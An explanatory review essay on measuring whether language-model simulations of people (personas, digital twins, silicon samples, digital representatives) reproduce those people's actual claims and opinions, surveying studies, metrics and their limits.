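# Whether claims a language model attributes to a person can stand in for that person's real views, and how to measure the match

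## What a simulated claim is and what it is compared with

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Given a description of a person and a question, a model will write an answer that the person might give. Researchers use these answers as synthetic survey responses, as the participants' responses in mock focus groups and as forecasts of public opinion. Two companies, Synthetic Users and Simile, build products on simulated participants (Yao, 2026, *More Is Not More*). An answer can read well and still be one that the person would reject. Checking it requires a record of what the person thinks and a way to compare the two.

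The unit of comparison is the claim, because whole answers are awkward to compare. A claim is one self-contained sentence stating a judgment, belief or recommendation that others could accept or reject. A stated claim is one the real person has made, in their own words or through survey answers. A simulated claim is one a language model generates as something a given person would hold.

Suppose a city plans a charge for driving into its centre, and a person sends in a short comment on the plan. The comment comes down to these stated claims:

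- R1: "Driving into the centre should cost money"
- R2: "Residents of the centre should be exempt"
- R3: "The money should go to buses"

A model with a description of the same person, and the same question to answer, produces these simulated claims:

- S1: "Everyone who drives in, residents included, should pay"
- S2: "Drivers cause the congestion and should bear its cost"
- S3: "The revenue should fund public services"
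- S4: "The charge will hurt shops"

The model was right that the person supports the charge but wrong about the exemption. Its claim about the revenue was nearly right but did not mention buses. S4 is harder to score because the person's comment does not mention shops.

### Persona, question and instruction

A persona is the information about a person that is given to the model, and it can be anything from one line of demographics to a long interview. Yao's experiment covers much of this range. The shortest persona gives only a job ("You are an elementary school teacher"). The second adds a name, age, race, gender and city, so the teacher becomes Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta. The third adds education, income, marriage, religion and politics in about 60 words, and the fullest adds a life story of about 150 words. The extra detail did not reliably widen the spread of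 opinion. All 20 people in the study are invented, so they have no real views to compare with the model's claims. Yao was measuring the variety of opinions, which doesn't require real people.

Material that real people have written can be given to a model with little or no editing. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) gave GPT-4 a Reddit user's past comments and a discussion thread, and had it write that user's next comment. The study also included a run with no comment history as a baseline.

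The model is then instructed to answer as the person. A typical wording, from *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), is "Respond authentically as this person would in real life, not as an AI." In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), the model receives the instruction, the persona and a multiple-choice question in a single input. It is told to stay unbiased and objective while faithfully reflecting the persona, but these requests can conflict, since many people are neither unbiased nor objective. The same paper states as a hypothesis, not a finding, that a model with realistic and adequate information can truthfully simulate a persona's opinion.

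A question has to be open to yield claims, because a multiple-choice question yields only a choice. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues for open questions in simulation for reasons that survey researchers have long accepted for people. Open questions suit topics where nobody knows the full range of answers in advance, and they do not steer the respondent towards the researcher's own categories. For example, a multiple-choice question about the driving charge would have produced S4 only if its writer had already thought of shops.

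### Splitting an answer into claims

The answer to an open question is a paragraph or more, and much of it is not claims. Yao therefore uses another model, DeepSeek v3.2, to extract the claims from every response. It keeps judgments, causal claims ("X leads to Y") and prescriptions ("We should do X"). It discards plain facts, practical how-to advice, self-introductions, pleasantries and empty hedges such as "It's complex". It splits any sentence that contains two claims, and each claim must make sense alone and stay close to the original wording.

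Suppose the simulated answer on the driving charge began: "As a nurse who commutes by car, I find this a hard one. The zone covers six square kilometres. Drivers cause the congestion and should bear its cost, but the charge will hurt shops." Extraction drops the first two sentences and turns the third into S2 and S4. A strict extractor would also split S2 in two, since a person can blame drivers for congestion without wanting to charge them for it. How finely to split claims is a choice, and models differ on it. In a trial on 50 responses, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 found 12 or 13 claims per response, while GPT-5.4-mini split compound claims more finely and found about 16.

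When the target is a real person, the discard rules can remove that person's actual view. If someone's honest view of the charge is "I can't decide", this procedure would record nothing for them.

Yao checked 398 claims extracted from 30 responses and judged 98.2% of them correct, leaving seven partly or wholly wrong. Yao, who also built the extraction procedure, was the only human judge. A separate model, Claude Sonnet, judged 98.4% of 1,851 claims from 150 responses correct, so the high figure is probably not due to Yao's leniency. Both percentages measure precision, the share of extracted claims that are correct, and not how many claims the extractor missed. The closest thing to a check for missed claims is the number extracted per thousand characters, which was lower for simulated group discussions (4.3) than for single answers (5.4). Yao attributes the difference to pleasantries in the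 discussions.

Yao also tested whether the extractor gives the same result twice. To decide when two differently worded claims count as the same one, Yao compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Yao treats two claims as the same when their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, exceeds 0.85. The overlap between two runs is the number of claims they share divided by the number of distinct claims across both. Three runs of DeepSeek over the same 50 responses had an average overlap of 0.948.

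When Kimi replaced DeepSeek, the average overlap between the two extractors' lists was only 0.57, and the overlap for individual responses ranged from 0 to 1. This hardly matters for Yao's purpose, because both extractors ranked the experimental conditions by variety in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.986). It matters much more when comparing one person with one simulation, because each side has only a handful of claims. Such a comparison should at least use the same extractor for both sides.

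Even then, Yao's checks all concern text that models wrote. People's own writing is shorter and less tidy. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey participants who answer with a chatbot's help, compared replies to an open question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The human-written replies had a median of 12 words and one theme, compared with 31 words and four themes for the model-written ones. The study didn't involve personas, but the difference suggests that the simulated list will often be longer than the person's own, as in the driving example.

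### Whose claims, and which record of them

Some simulations aim to represent a named public figure. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) builds its personas for members of the parliament from either a summary of the politician's Wikipedia article or a list of attributes (name, gender, age, birthplace, country, party and political group). It then adds speeches about a proposal and has the model vote as that member. Public figures are convenient to simulate because so much about them is on record, but their actual statements may also be in the model's training text, so a good match could be partly recall.

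Other simulations, commonly called digital twins, represent a private individual and can draw only on data about that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) ran the same study on survey participants and their 1,001 twins, with each twin in the same experimental condition as its human counterpart. One task tested whether twins are more easily swayed than people by having both state an attitude, consider the opposite view and then state their attitude again.

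The third kind of target is a population. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) conditions a model on many narrative life stories, resamples the stories by demographics, and compares the distribution of simulated answers with real results from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Its simulated distributions were closer to the real ones than those produced by standard persona prompts. However, a simulation can match a population and still be wrong about the individuals in it. If 60 of 100 people support the driving charge, a simulation that also finds 60 supporters matches the population exactly. It could still be wrong about 80 of the 100 people, if its supporters were all 40 real opponents and 20 of the real supporters.

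What the simulation has to match depends on the record of the person's views. Survey answers are the easiest to score because the person and the model choose from the same list, and parliamentary votes work the same way. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) uses a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who repeated 17 tasks in a later round of questions, so a digital twin's errors can be compared with people's own inconsistency. However, survey answers show a person's views only on the topics that the survey's designers chose to include.

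Free text covers what the person chose to bring up, but it mixes content with style. Zhang and Ma also compared twins with people's own writing in English and Chinese. In English, more detailed personas brought the content of the twins' texts closer to the human texts. In both languages, people still named more specific people, places and dates than any twin did, however detailed its persona. Comparing raw text would lower the simulation's score for that difference in style, and splitting both texts into claims removes much of it.

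Free text can also mislead readers about what a study tested. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked readers to pick his real answer from a set of five. Experts on his work chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had a cross-section of the British public judge simulated answers to questions from a televised political debate. In both studies, third parties judged whether the text was plausible as that person's, but a plausible text can still contain claims that the person would disown.

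The remaining kind of record is the person's reaction to the simulated claims themselves. A researcher shows S1 to S4 to the person who wrote R1 to R3 and asks which of them they accept. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) does something similar. Its model uses information that includes a South Korean survey participant's answers to seven questionnaire items to predict how accurate that participant found each of 36 claims about COVID-19 in May 2020. But the claims came from the survey and were the same for everyone, rather than being simulated for each participant.

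### Volunteering, endorsing and believing

People volunteer a claim when they make it unprompted, and endorse it when they agree after being shown it. Free text records volunteered claims, while reactions and most survey answers record endorsed ones. The gap between them is large. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 American presidential election, in which people named the one issue that had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was on a list of five options, 58% chose it. Without a list, 35% volunteered it, and 43% gave an answer that was not among the five. *Other problems with polls*, a page from a psychology textbook, cites a study by Schuman and Presser that found a wider gap. When asked what children most need to learn for life, 61.5% of people picked "to think for themselves" from a list, and 4.6% volunteered it without one.

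Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, uses the ordinary rules of conversation to explain most of the gap between what people mention unprompted and what they select from a list. If someone asked what you did today, you would not mention taking a shower, but you would tick it on a list. People leave out what seems too obvious to be informative and what they are not sure the questioner wants to hear about. Listing an item shows that the questioner wants to know about it, which removes both reasons for leaving it out. A list may also remind people of things they would not have thought of, but Schwarz considers this the lesser cause, because the same gap appears for daily activities that nobody needs reminding of.

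The absence of S4 from the person's comment is weak evidence that they reject it. They may think the harm to shops is too obvious to mention or beside the point, or they may never have considered it. Scoring simulated claims only against those the person volunteered would count S4 as an error in all of these cases.

Endorsement errs in the other direction. Pew Research Center warns of acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever statement one is shown, which is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents. Someone who agrees with S3 may have no view on the revenue. Question order also matters, because people who have just answered a closed question on a topic are much more likely to mention what it covered when they answer an open one. A researcher who wants both records should collect the stated claims first and then show the simulated ones.

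A person's private beliefs can also differ from the claims they state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can believe something without having it in mind, and most of what anyone believes is out of mind at any given moment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a belief occurrent while it is at the front of the mind and standing when it is not. Someone can therefore believe S4 for years without saying it. People also misreport beliefs they have in mind. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) studies the bias that arises when respondents withhold the truth for fear that others will judge or punish them. A shopkeeper among keen cyclists might publicly endorse the charge while privately resenting it. If a simulation of that shopkeeper produced S4, it would be right about the belief but score badly against the stated claims,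 and neither the comment nor the survey answer would show that it was right.

### From belief-based claims to simulated surveys

Researchers were generating claims from people's beliefs before the current chatbots existed. In *Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims*, Alshomary, Chen and colleagues (2021) wanted arguments that suit their audience, so they set the task of writing a claim that is relevant to a topic and fits a given set of beliefs. They used about 51,000 claims by 5,189 users of the website debate.org. Each user's persona was their stance, for or against, on up to 48 controversial issues such as abortion and the death penalty. To get the users' own claims, the researchers kept the sentence in each argument that a claim detector scored highest. In a check of 100 arguments, the detector had picked a proper claim 81% of the time. This is well below Yao's 98.2%, though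 the tool was older and the task different. Both figures are for text written by people.

They scored the output mainly by its word overlap with what the user had written, using two standard measures, BLEU and METEOR. On the simplest version of BLEU, which counts shared single words, adding the stances raised one system from 9.6% to 12.0% and the other from 18.2% to 18.4%. They also trained a classifier to guess a user's stances from the generated claims. Its average accuracy was 0.54 with the persona and 0.50 without it. On the users' real claims it was 0.52, so the classifier could infer little even from those. Human raters also struggled, inferring the right stance from 42% of the real claims and 45% of those generated by the best version of the system. It is evidently hard to infer an author's other opinions from a single sentence, whether a person or a model wrote it.

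Survey simulation with language models took shape in 2023. According to *The Average Patient* (2026), Argyle and colleagues found that models could reproduce some aggregate opinions of subpopulations, while Santurkar and colleagues found that the models' opinion distributions differed from those of the groups they were supposed to represent. ClaimSim, the method in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), has a model generate diverse claims about a survey question before answering it. The answers became more varied and in most cases closer to the real distribution, though not consistently across tasks.

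People who work with such simulations, or object to them, take three positions on their use. The most confident is that a model with enough information about a person can stand in for that person. A more cautious position accepts simulated claims for groups and for describing the range of opinion, but not for any particular person. The sceptical position is that a simulated claim cannot replace asking the person, however closely it matches their real view.

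## The case that a well-informed simulation can stand in for a person

People who are most confident in simulation start from the fact that a person's opinions tend to be related. Someone who votes Green, cycles to work and worries about air quality may never have mentioned road pricing, but a guess that they support it would be right more often than chance. A model given enough information about a person should therefore be able to infer much of the rest. It need not be perfect, because people don't reproduce their own answers perfectly either. If someone repeats only four answers in five when a researcher asks again two weeks later, a simulation that matches four in five predicts their answers as well as their own earlier answers do.

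*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of this argument. The paper first appeared under another title and used simulations run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the current version, the researchers reran the simulations on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and changed how they report the results.

### Two hours of interview

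Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked 99 scripted questions and about 80 improvised follow-ups. The researchers took the script from an existing interview study, the American Voices Project, so that they could not tailor it to the questions whose answers the model would later predict. The script starts with the participant's life story and moves on to family, work, health, money, religion, policing and politics. Participants spoke an average of 6,491 words each.

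The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers prepared five personas for each participant. The demographic persona gave only ideology, party, race, gender and age, and another was a paragraph the participant wrote about themselves. The remaining three consisted of the participant's other survey answers, the interview transcript, and both together. The model had to predict the person's answers to 150 GSS questions, and only exact matches counted. The researchers had dropped 27 further questions because the interview asked nearly the same thing, such as whether the person was born in the United States.

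Random guessing would get 35% of the answers right, and always guessing the sample's most common answer would get 59.3%. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers at the retest.

| Information given to the model | GPT-4o, raw | GPT-4o, normalized | Opus 5.5, raw | Opus 5.5, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 0.71 | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Self-written paragraph | 56.2% | 0.71 | 59.7% | 0.76 |
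| Survey answers | 64.9% | 0.82 | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Interview | 65.6% | 0.83 | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 0.86 | 72.8% | 0.92 |

With demographics alone, even the newer model is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Adding an interview or a set of survey answers raises accuracy by about nine points, and adding both raises it by twelve. A small part of the interview provides much of the benefit. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

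Two comparisons support the idea that the gain comes from knowing the person. Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, reached 72.6% from people's demographics and other survey answers, so those answers carry a lot of information about the one being predicted. But the trees needed about 840 other participants' answers to each target question, which the simulation never saw. The researchers also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers. It reached 75.2% with the interviews and surveys but 62.2% with only demographics, so training on the right questions did little good without more information about the individual.

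### From raw to normalized accuracy

The normalized columns in the table come from a division:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the simulation matched ÷ share of answers the person repeated

Suppose a participant repeats 120 of their 150 answers at the retest, and the simulation matches 108 of the original 150. Raw accuracy is 72%, retest consistency is 80%, and normalized accuracy is 0.90. For the whole sample, 72.8 divided by 79.5 gives 0.92. (The published figures average each person's own ratio, which is why some are a hundredth higher than the two averages would give.)

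This division makes weak predictions look strong. Random guessing gets a normalized accuracy of about 0.44, and always choosing the most common answer gets 0.75 without any knowledge of the individual, so the score of 0.92 should be compared with 0.75 rather than zero. The widely quoted 2024 result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own retest, was also normalized. Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy next to retest consistency in their main text and put the normalized values in a supplement. They also calculate how much of the gap between the demographic simulation and the retest each richer persona closes. The persona that combines interview and survey answers closes 65% of the gap, a more informative figure than the normalized 0.92.

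A simulation's accuracy can also exceed the person's retest consistency. Someone torn about the driving charge might support it on four days out of five, at random. They would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A simulation that always answers "support" would match them 80% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 1.18 (0.8 ÷ 0.68). A simulation can therefore score 1 and still miss much about a person's settled views.

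When people retake a survey, those who remember their first answers will repeat them, which raises the standard the simulation has to meet. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with an earlier study that estimated the reliability of 131 of the same questions from interviews two years apart. The retest correlations averaged 0.81, compared with an estimated reliability of 0.73. They conclude that few opinions changed in two weeks and that some participants may have remembered what they said. Even so, the retest is a fairer benchmark than expecting the simulation to match 100% of a person's answers.

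### How well it does on opinions

Many GSS questions are about plain facts, such as whether the person has a supervisor at work. These don't count as claims, so the questions on attitudes matter more here. Given both interview and survey answers, the simulation matched 71% of people's answers on political attitudes and voting, while people repeated 78% of their own. On social and moral attitudes, the figures were 69% and 79%.

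The gap between the simulation and the retest is wider after correcting for matches that occur by chance. Cohen's kappa makes this correction, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On political attitudes, the simulation's kappa was 0.41 and the retest's was 0.56. On social and moral attitudes, they were 0.40 and 0.62. Predictions from demographics had a much lower kappa of 0.16 on both kinds of question. Dividing the simulation's kappa by the retest's, as for normalized accuracy, gives about 0.73 for political attitudes and 0.65 for social and moral attitudes. These scores are substantial, but they do not suggest that the simulation is a near-perfect substitute for the person.

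To find out where the correct answers came from, the researchers had Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and check whether each participant had already answered each GSS question. Participants had stated the answer outright for 10.5% of the questions, and had stated or implied it for 41.4%. For example, a participant who had been on disability benefit for 17 years evidently had no supervisor at work. For political attitudes, the figures were only 2% and 26%. The model had to infer most opinions from fairly distant evidence. It might predict someone's view of the death penalty from their saying they were very liberal on almost everything.

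Some of this inference works, since the interview simulation was 5 points more accurate than the demographic one even on questions where the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied an answer. But the model also overstates how closely a person's opinions are related. The correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.26 among the participants and 0.38 in the simulations with both interview and survey answers. The people most at risk of being misrepresented are those whose views are unusual for their ideology, such as a Green voter who drives to work and hates the charge.

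### The Twin-2K-500 dataset

A second body of evidence comes from questionnaires alone. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves in early 2025 and published the data, which Zhang and Ma used in their study of digital twins. Participants spent an average of 2.42 hours across the four waves. The first three waves contained 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, along with classic experiments on judgment and shopping decisions. The fourth wave, two weeks later, repeated the experiments and the shopping decisions, which totaled 88 questions.

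Those 88 questions are the test. The model receives everything else as text, with each question followed by its options and the person's answer, and predicts what that person said the first time. The scoring is gentler than in the interview study, because a near miss earns partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ range of the scale)

If a person chooses 6 on a seven-point scale and the twin chooses 4, the distance is 2 and the range is 6, so the twin scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. On yes-or-no questions, it scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

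The twins averaged 71.72%, against 81.72% for the participants' own retest, and Toubia and colleagues give the ratio as 87.67%. This ratio is not directly comparable to the interview simulation's nearly identical 0.88, because the two studies used different questions and scoring. Because the twins' scoring gives partial credit, random guessing scores 59.17%, or 0.72 of the retest score. The twins' average is about 56% of the way from random guessing to the retest.

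Accuracy stayed between about 68% and 72% across more than a dozen variations in the model, the format of the persona or the instructions. It fell to 68.02% when a summary replaced the full answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, a later test of twins from this dataset, found that full personas barely improved on demographics alone, as Park and colleagues note.

Another weakness of the dataset as evidence about claims is that most of its 88 questions concern gambles, puzzles, estimates and purchases. Some of the errors on the opinion questions are large. About 45% of participants supported increased deportations, but at most 26% of the twins did, since 74.1% opposed them. In another task, about 45% of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a smaller risk of death than the disease, compared with only 4% of the twins. Toubia and colleagues suggest that the twins' answers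 may reflect more trust in doctors than people have, and that the model may represent conservative views on polarised topics poorly. Even with hundreds of a person's answers as input, a twin can still give answers that reflect the model's defaults instead of that person's views.

### Representatives who leave the outcome unchanged

A stand-in may not need to match every answer the person would give. A delegate at a meeting can use different words from the absent member, provided the meeting reaches the same decision. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) based a definition and an experiment on this idea in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*.

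Their data came from small-group debates in the United Kingdom. Three to five people each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator then drafted a statement that the group might agree on. Each member critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it in response. Members did not see one another's opinions or critiques.

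A digital representative is a model that writes one member's critique. It receives the question, the member's written opinion, the draft statement and sometimes further information about the member. The researchers had 1,662 of these debates with 2,290 participants. They trained models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to assign higher probability to the critiques that 1,828 of the participants had written. They then tested the models on the other 462 participants, in 330 debates. No person or question appeared in both the training and test sets.

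For the test, the researchers took a finished debate and replaced one member's critique, or everyone's, with one written by a representative. The mediator then wrote a new revised statement. A separate model estimated how much each replaced member would agree with the new statement and with the original one. Estimated agreement fell significantly when untrained models wrote the critiques. With trained models, it fell little or not at all, even when they replaced the whole group.

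The researchers also had a much larger model, PaLM 2, judge the new statements against the originals. When only one critique changed, PaLM 2 rated the results about equally whichever model had written it. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tends to disregard outlying critiques. Replacing everyone's critiques separated the models more clearly, and the larger trained model did best. The whole-group test is more convincing because a mediator that disregards a lone dissenter will also disregard a representative that gets the dissenter's view wrong.

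### Why the same outcome does not require the same claims

Jarrett and colleagues define how far a set of representatives departs from the real people as follows:

departure = max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω)] with the real people, E[Q(ω)] with the representatives)

Here τ is a procedure for turning what people write into a decision, ω is the resulting decision, and Q is the value each participant assigns to it. E is the average over repeated runs, and L measures the difference between the two averages. The representatives are equivalent to the people if the two averages are the same for every procedure and every way of valuing decisions under consideration.

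A perfect clone, which writes everything with the same probability as the person, passes this test automatically, but a representative can also pass without being a clone. If a feature of what people write affects neither the procedure's output nor the value of the decision, a representative can change it freely and still pass. The researchers prove that when such a feature exists, the set of equivalent representatives is strictly larger than the set of clones. The feature may be wording, which is harmless to change, but it can also be a whole claim.

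Suppose the person who commented on the driving charge joins a group of five. They want residents of the centre to be exempt (R2), but their representative writes that everyone should pay, including residents (S1). The other four members all ask for the exemption, so the mediator keeps it in the final statement. The person gets the same outcome they would have obtained by attending, so the representative succeeds if judged by outcomes, even though it stated the opposite of the person's view.

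In one respect, the standard is stricter than a requirement to copy people closely. A representative that is nearly right at each step can still lead a long discussion to a different outcome, because each small error changes what everyone responds to next. The experiment hardly tests this, since the representatives wrote at only one step. It also used one mediator and one model of agreement, whereas the definition takes the worst case over a set of mediators and a set of models.

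The representatives could also read the opinion the participant had just written, which gave them another advantage. In one example about a wealth tax, the participant's real critique warns that the rich will leave if the tax is too severe, and notes that the participant had already said this. The larger trained model's critique made the same point. Predicting which point the person would repeat may deserve some credit, but the model did not have to infer an opinion the person had never expressed. The smaller trained model's critique only agreed with the draft and praised it for capturing the nuances.

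### What the supporters concede

Park and colleagues supply the best evidence for this position, but they write that their findings do not establish that simulated observations "can, or should, replace human observations". They also found that the simulations failed in the economic games, where interviews and survey answers did not improve the predictions at all, and no simulation came closer to people's choices than the sample average did. They suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money is at stake. This is a smaller problem for simulating what people say than for simulating what they do, but it does limit how far a simulation could stand in for a person.

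All their data are in English and from the United States. Good personas are also expensive to collect, and participants received $60 for the interview and first round of tasks. The researchers therefore recommend the method mainly where one simulation will serve many purposes, and where the interview covers the subject of the later questions. They disclose that three of them cofounded the simulation company Simile and a fourth holds equity in it. The study's design, data collection and first analyses came before the company.

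Supporters of digital twins make similar concessions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin a "lossy representation", since no set of answers captures a whole person, and requires only that its output be realistic enough to be useful. How realistic the output must be depends on the use. An error rate that a company could tolerate in early product research might be unacceptable in a public consultation, where each wrong claim misrepresents a citizen.

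Jarrett and colleagues limit the use of their representatives more strictly. They intend them to simulate group decisions so that designers can improve a procedure before using it, not to take over people's responsibility for those decisions. Any procedure improved this way would still need testing with real participants. They also accept that the strongest reason to call something a representative is that the person it represents endorses it. Their experiment instead used a model's estimate of agreement and did not ask participants whether they accepted the critiques written for them.

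## The case that simulations serve for groups but not for individuals

As the driving-charge example showed, a simulation can get a group's total right while being wrong about most of its members. Many users of opinion data need only the total, and some need less. A council drafting a consultation, for example, may only want to know which objections to expect, whoever makes them. People who take the middle position accept simulated claims for these purposes only.

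A model can produce a good list of the views that exist but badly misestimate how many people hold each one, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Silicon samples

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues introduced the idea of simulating a sample and its usual name, silicon sampling. They gave GPT-3 short backstories that combined the demographic details of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and had it answer as those people. Wang (2026) recounts in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* that, on a set of political questions, the simulated answers correlated with one another much as the human answers did.

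In one of their tests, the model received 11 of a person's survey answers and had to predict a twelfth. Although the model was predicting individual answers, the researchers scored it by comparing distributions, as *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) points out. The score therefore showed how closely the simulated sample matched the human one, not how many people the model got right. Later results were less favourable even for samples. Wang lists findings that simulated answers vary less than human ones and shift with the wording of the prompt.

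### Right about the group, wrong about the person

In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, Wang and Siu measured how accurately simulations matched the same people individually and as a group. They recruited 51 Americans who work with documents every day, and each recorded spoken answers to an interview about that work, totaling about 43 minutes per person. Within a day of the interview, the participants rated four ideas for AI tools, such as one that turns documents into interactive audio, and answered open questions about them. They repeated the ratings and questions three days later.

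The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate each participant and called the simulation an agent. Before answering a question, the agent retrieved the most relevant passages of the interview and wrote a short reflection on the person. Other agents had only basic details, such as the person's job, or no information about the person.

| Who answers | Exact matches with the person's first answers | Distance from the group's ratings, 1–7 scales | Distance from the group's ratings, 0–10 scale |
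|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, three days later | 44.6% | 0.175 | 0.211 |
| Agents with interviews | 30.0% | 0.227 | 0.487 |
| Agents with basic details | 25.9% | 0.393 | 0.513 |
| Agents with no information | 25.6% | 1.058 | 1.678 |

The distances are in scale points. They give the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The interviews did little to improve individual accuracy. The three kinds of agent did not differ significantly on the study's measures of error, agreement and correlation. People's own consistency was also low, far below the 79.5% that Park and colleagues found for the General Social Survey, perhaps because the participants were forming opinions about tools they had never used.

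The interviews clearly improved the match to the group's ratings. An agent with no information gave almost everything 6 out of 7, whereas the agents with interviews gave low ratings about as often as people did. Wang and Siu call their agents "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise". The calibration is good on the seven-point scales, but not on the 0–10 scale for how likely people were to recommend the tool. There, the distance between the agents' distribution of ratings and people's was more than twice that of the human retest and barely smaller than with basic details. These distances also pool the ratings of all four ideas, so they don't show which idea people like best, which is what a design team mostly wants to know.

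The open answers show more clearly what the agents got right. People and agents raised the same main themes about the audio tool: it would help with long documents on a commute, but it had to be accurate, keep data private and work with existing software. However, about 30% of the people rejected the idea outright, with comments such as "I'm not a big audiobook guy", while only one of the 51 agents did. Someone who read only the simulated answers would have learned what people worry about but greatly underestimated how many did not want the product.

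A simulated test of one idea cost $1.27, compared with $12.50 for a human session. But the good match on the seven-point scales depended on interviewing the participants first, which reduces the saving unless a team reuses the interviews for many tests.

### How a model gets a group right

When a model gets a group's total right, the simplest explanation is that its errors about individuals cancel out. But a model can also get the total right without simulating anyone well, by associating a typical answer with the group's name.

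Wang's European study supports this second explanation. It simulated 685 respondents in each of 30 countries on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, using two small open models. When the persona gave only gender, age and year of birth, simulated and real country averages were uncorrelated (a median of −0.03 across the questions). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding details such as education, income and politics did not consistently raise it further, and the match with individuals within each country stayed negligible.

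Even the simulated country averages were not very useful. Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries estimated a country's actual level more accurately than any version of the simulation and ranked countries about as well. The models also ranked countries backwards on some questions because the prompt gave the answer scale as numbers without labels, and the models read it in the wrong direction. Naming the ends of the scale in words fixed this. Both models are weak by the standards of 2026, so these figures may understate what a current model can do.

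If a model's figure for a country is an assumption about the country, simulating hundreds of its residents may add little to asking for the figure directly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that asking directly works better. A silicon sample treats each simulated answer as a random draw from the answers that such people would give. If 70% would choose A and 30% B, 100 runs should produce about 70 As. But models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one answer. On some questions, the most probable answer was more than a million times as probable as the next, so almost every run would give the same result.

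The same model gave the correct 70–30 split when asked to describe the distribution in a single answer. Across the study, asking for the distribution directly cut the gap from the human results by more than half, to a distance of 0.22, so 22% of the answers would have to change to match the human ones. Raising the model's randomness setting did not correct the simulated samples.

Neither approach shows whether the simulated people hold realistic combinations of views. Suppose 60% of residents support the driving charge and 50% want an exemption for people who live in the centre. A simulation can match both figures and still be wrong about how many residents hold both views, which could be anything from 10% to 50%. Those residents may be the ones the council most needs to understand.

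Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem. They treated each person's answers to 100 survey questions as a point, and found the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, is:

coverage gap = 95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest simulated person ÷ 95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest other real person

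A second sample of real people scores 1, and higher scores mean that some real people have no close counterpart in the simulation. On American answers to the World Values Survey, six models given demographic personas scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A baseline that drew each answer at random from the real distribution for that question, regardless of the person's other answers, scored 1.16.

This comparison favours the random draws, which used the real distributions. But even when the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match those distributions, the scores fell only to between 1.13 and 1.15. Stronger models and longer records of each simulated person's earlier answers helped in some cases, but none reached the human level. Three of the six models produced only people who resembled typical respondents and missed the unusual ones. So a simulation that estimates one percentage well may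 still poorly represent the kinds of people in the group.

### Claims for each demographic trait

Some of these failures might come from making the model answer too soon. ClaimSim, a method from *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, has the model write five claims about the survey question for each of the person's traits, such as sex, education or religion, in separate runs. The model summarizes the claims for each trait, noting where they agree and conflict. It then answers as the person, using the full demographic profile and all the summaries.

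The researchers tested this on 100 people and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion from the World Values Survey. They compared ClaimSim with answering directly and with reasoning step by step, using three models on each topic. ClaimSim gave more varied answers, and of the three methods, its distribution was the closest to the real one in five of the nine combinations of model and topic and the furthest from it in the other four. It did not reliably improve predictions for individuals. On the gender questions, it lowered GPT-4o mini's exact matches from 40% to 30%, and the researchers describe all three methods as only slightly better than random guessing.

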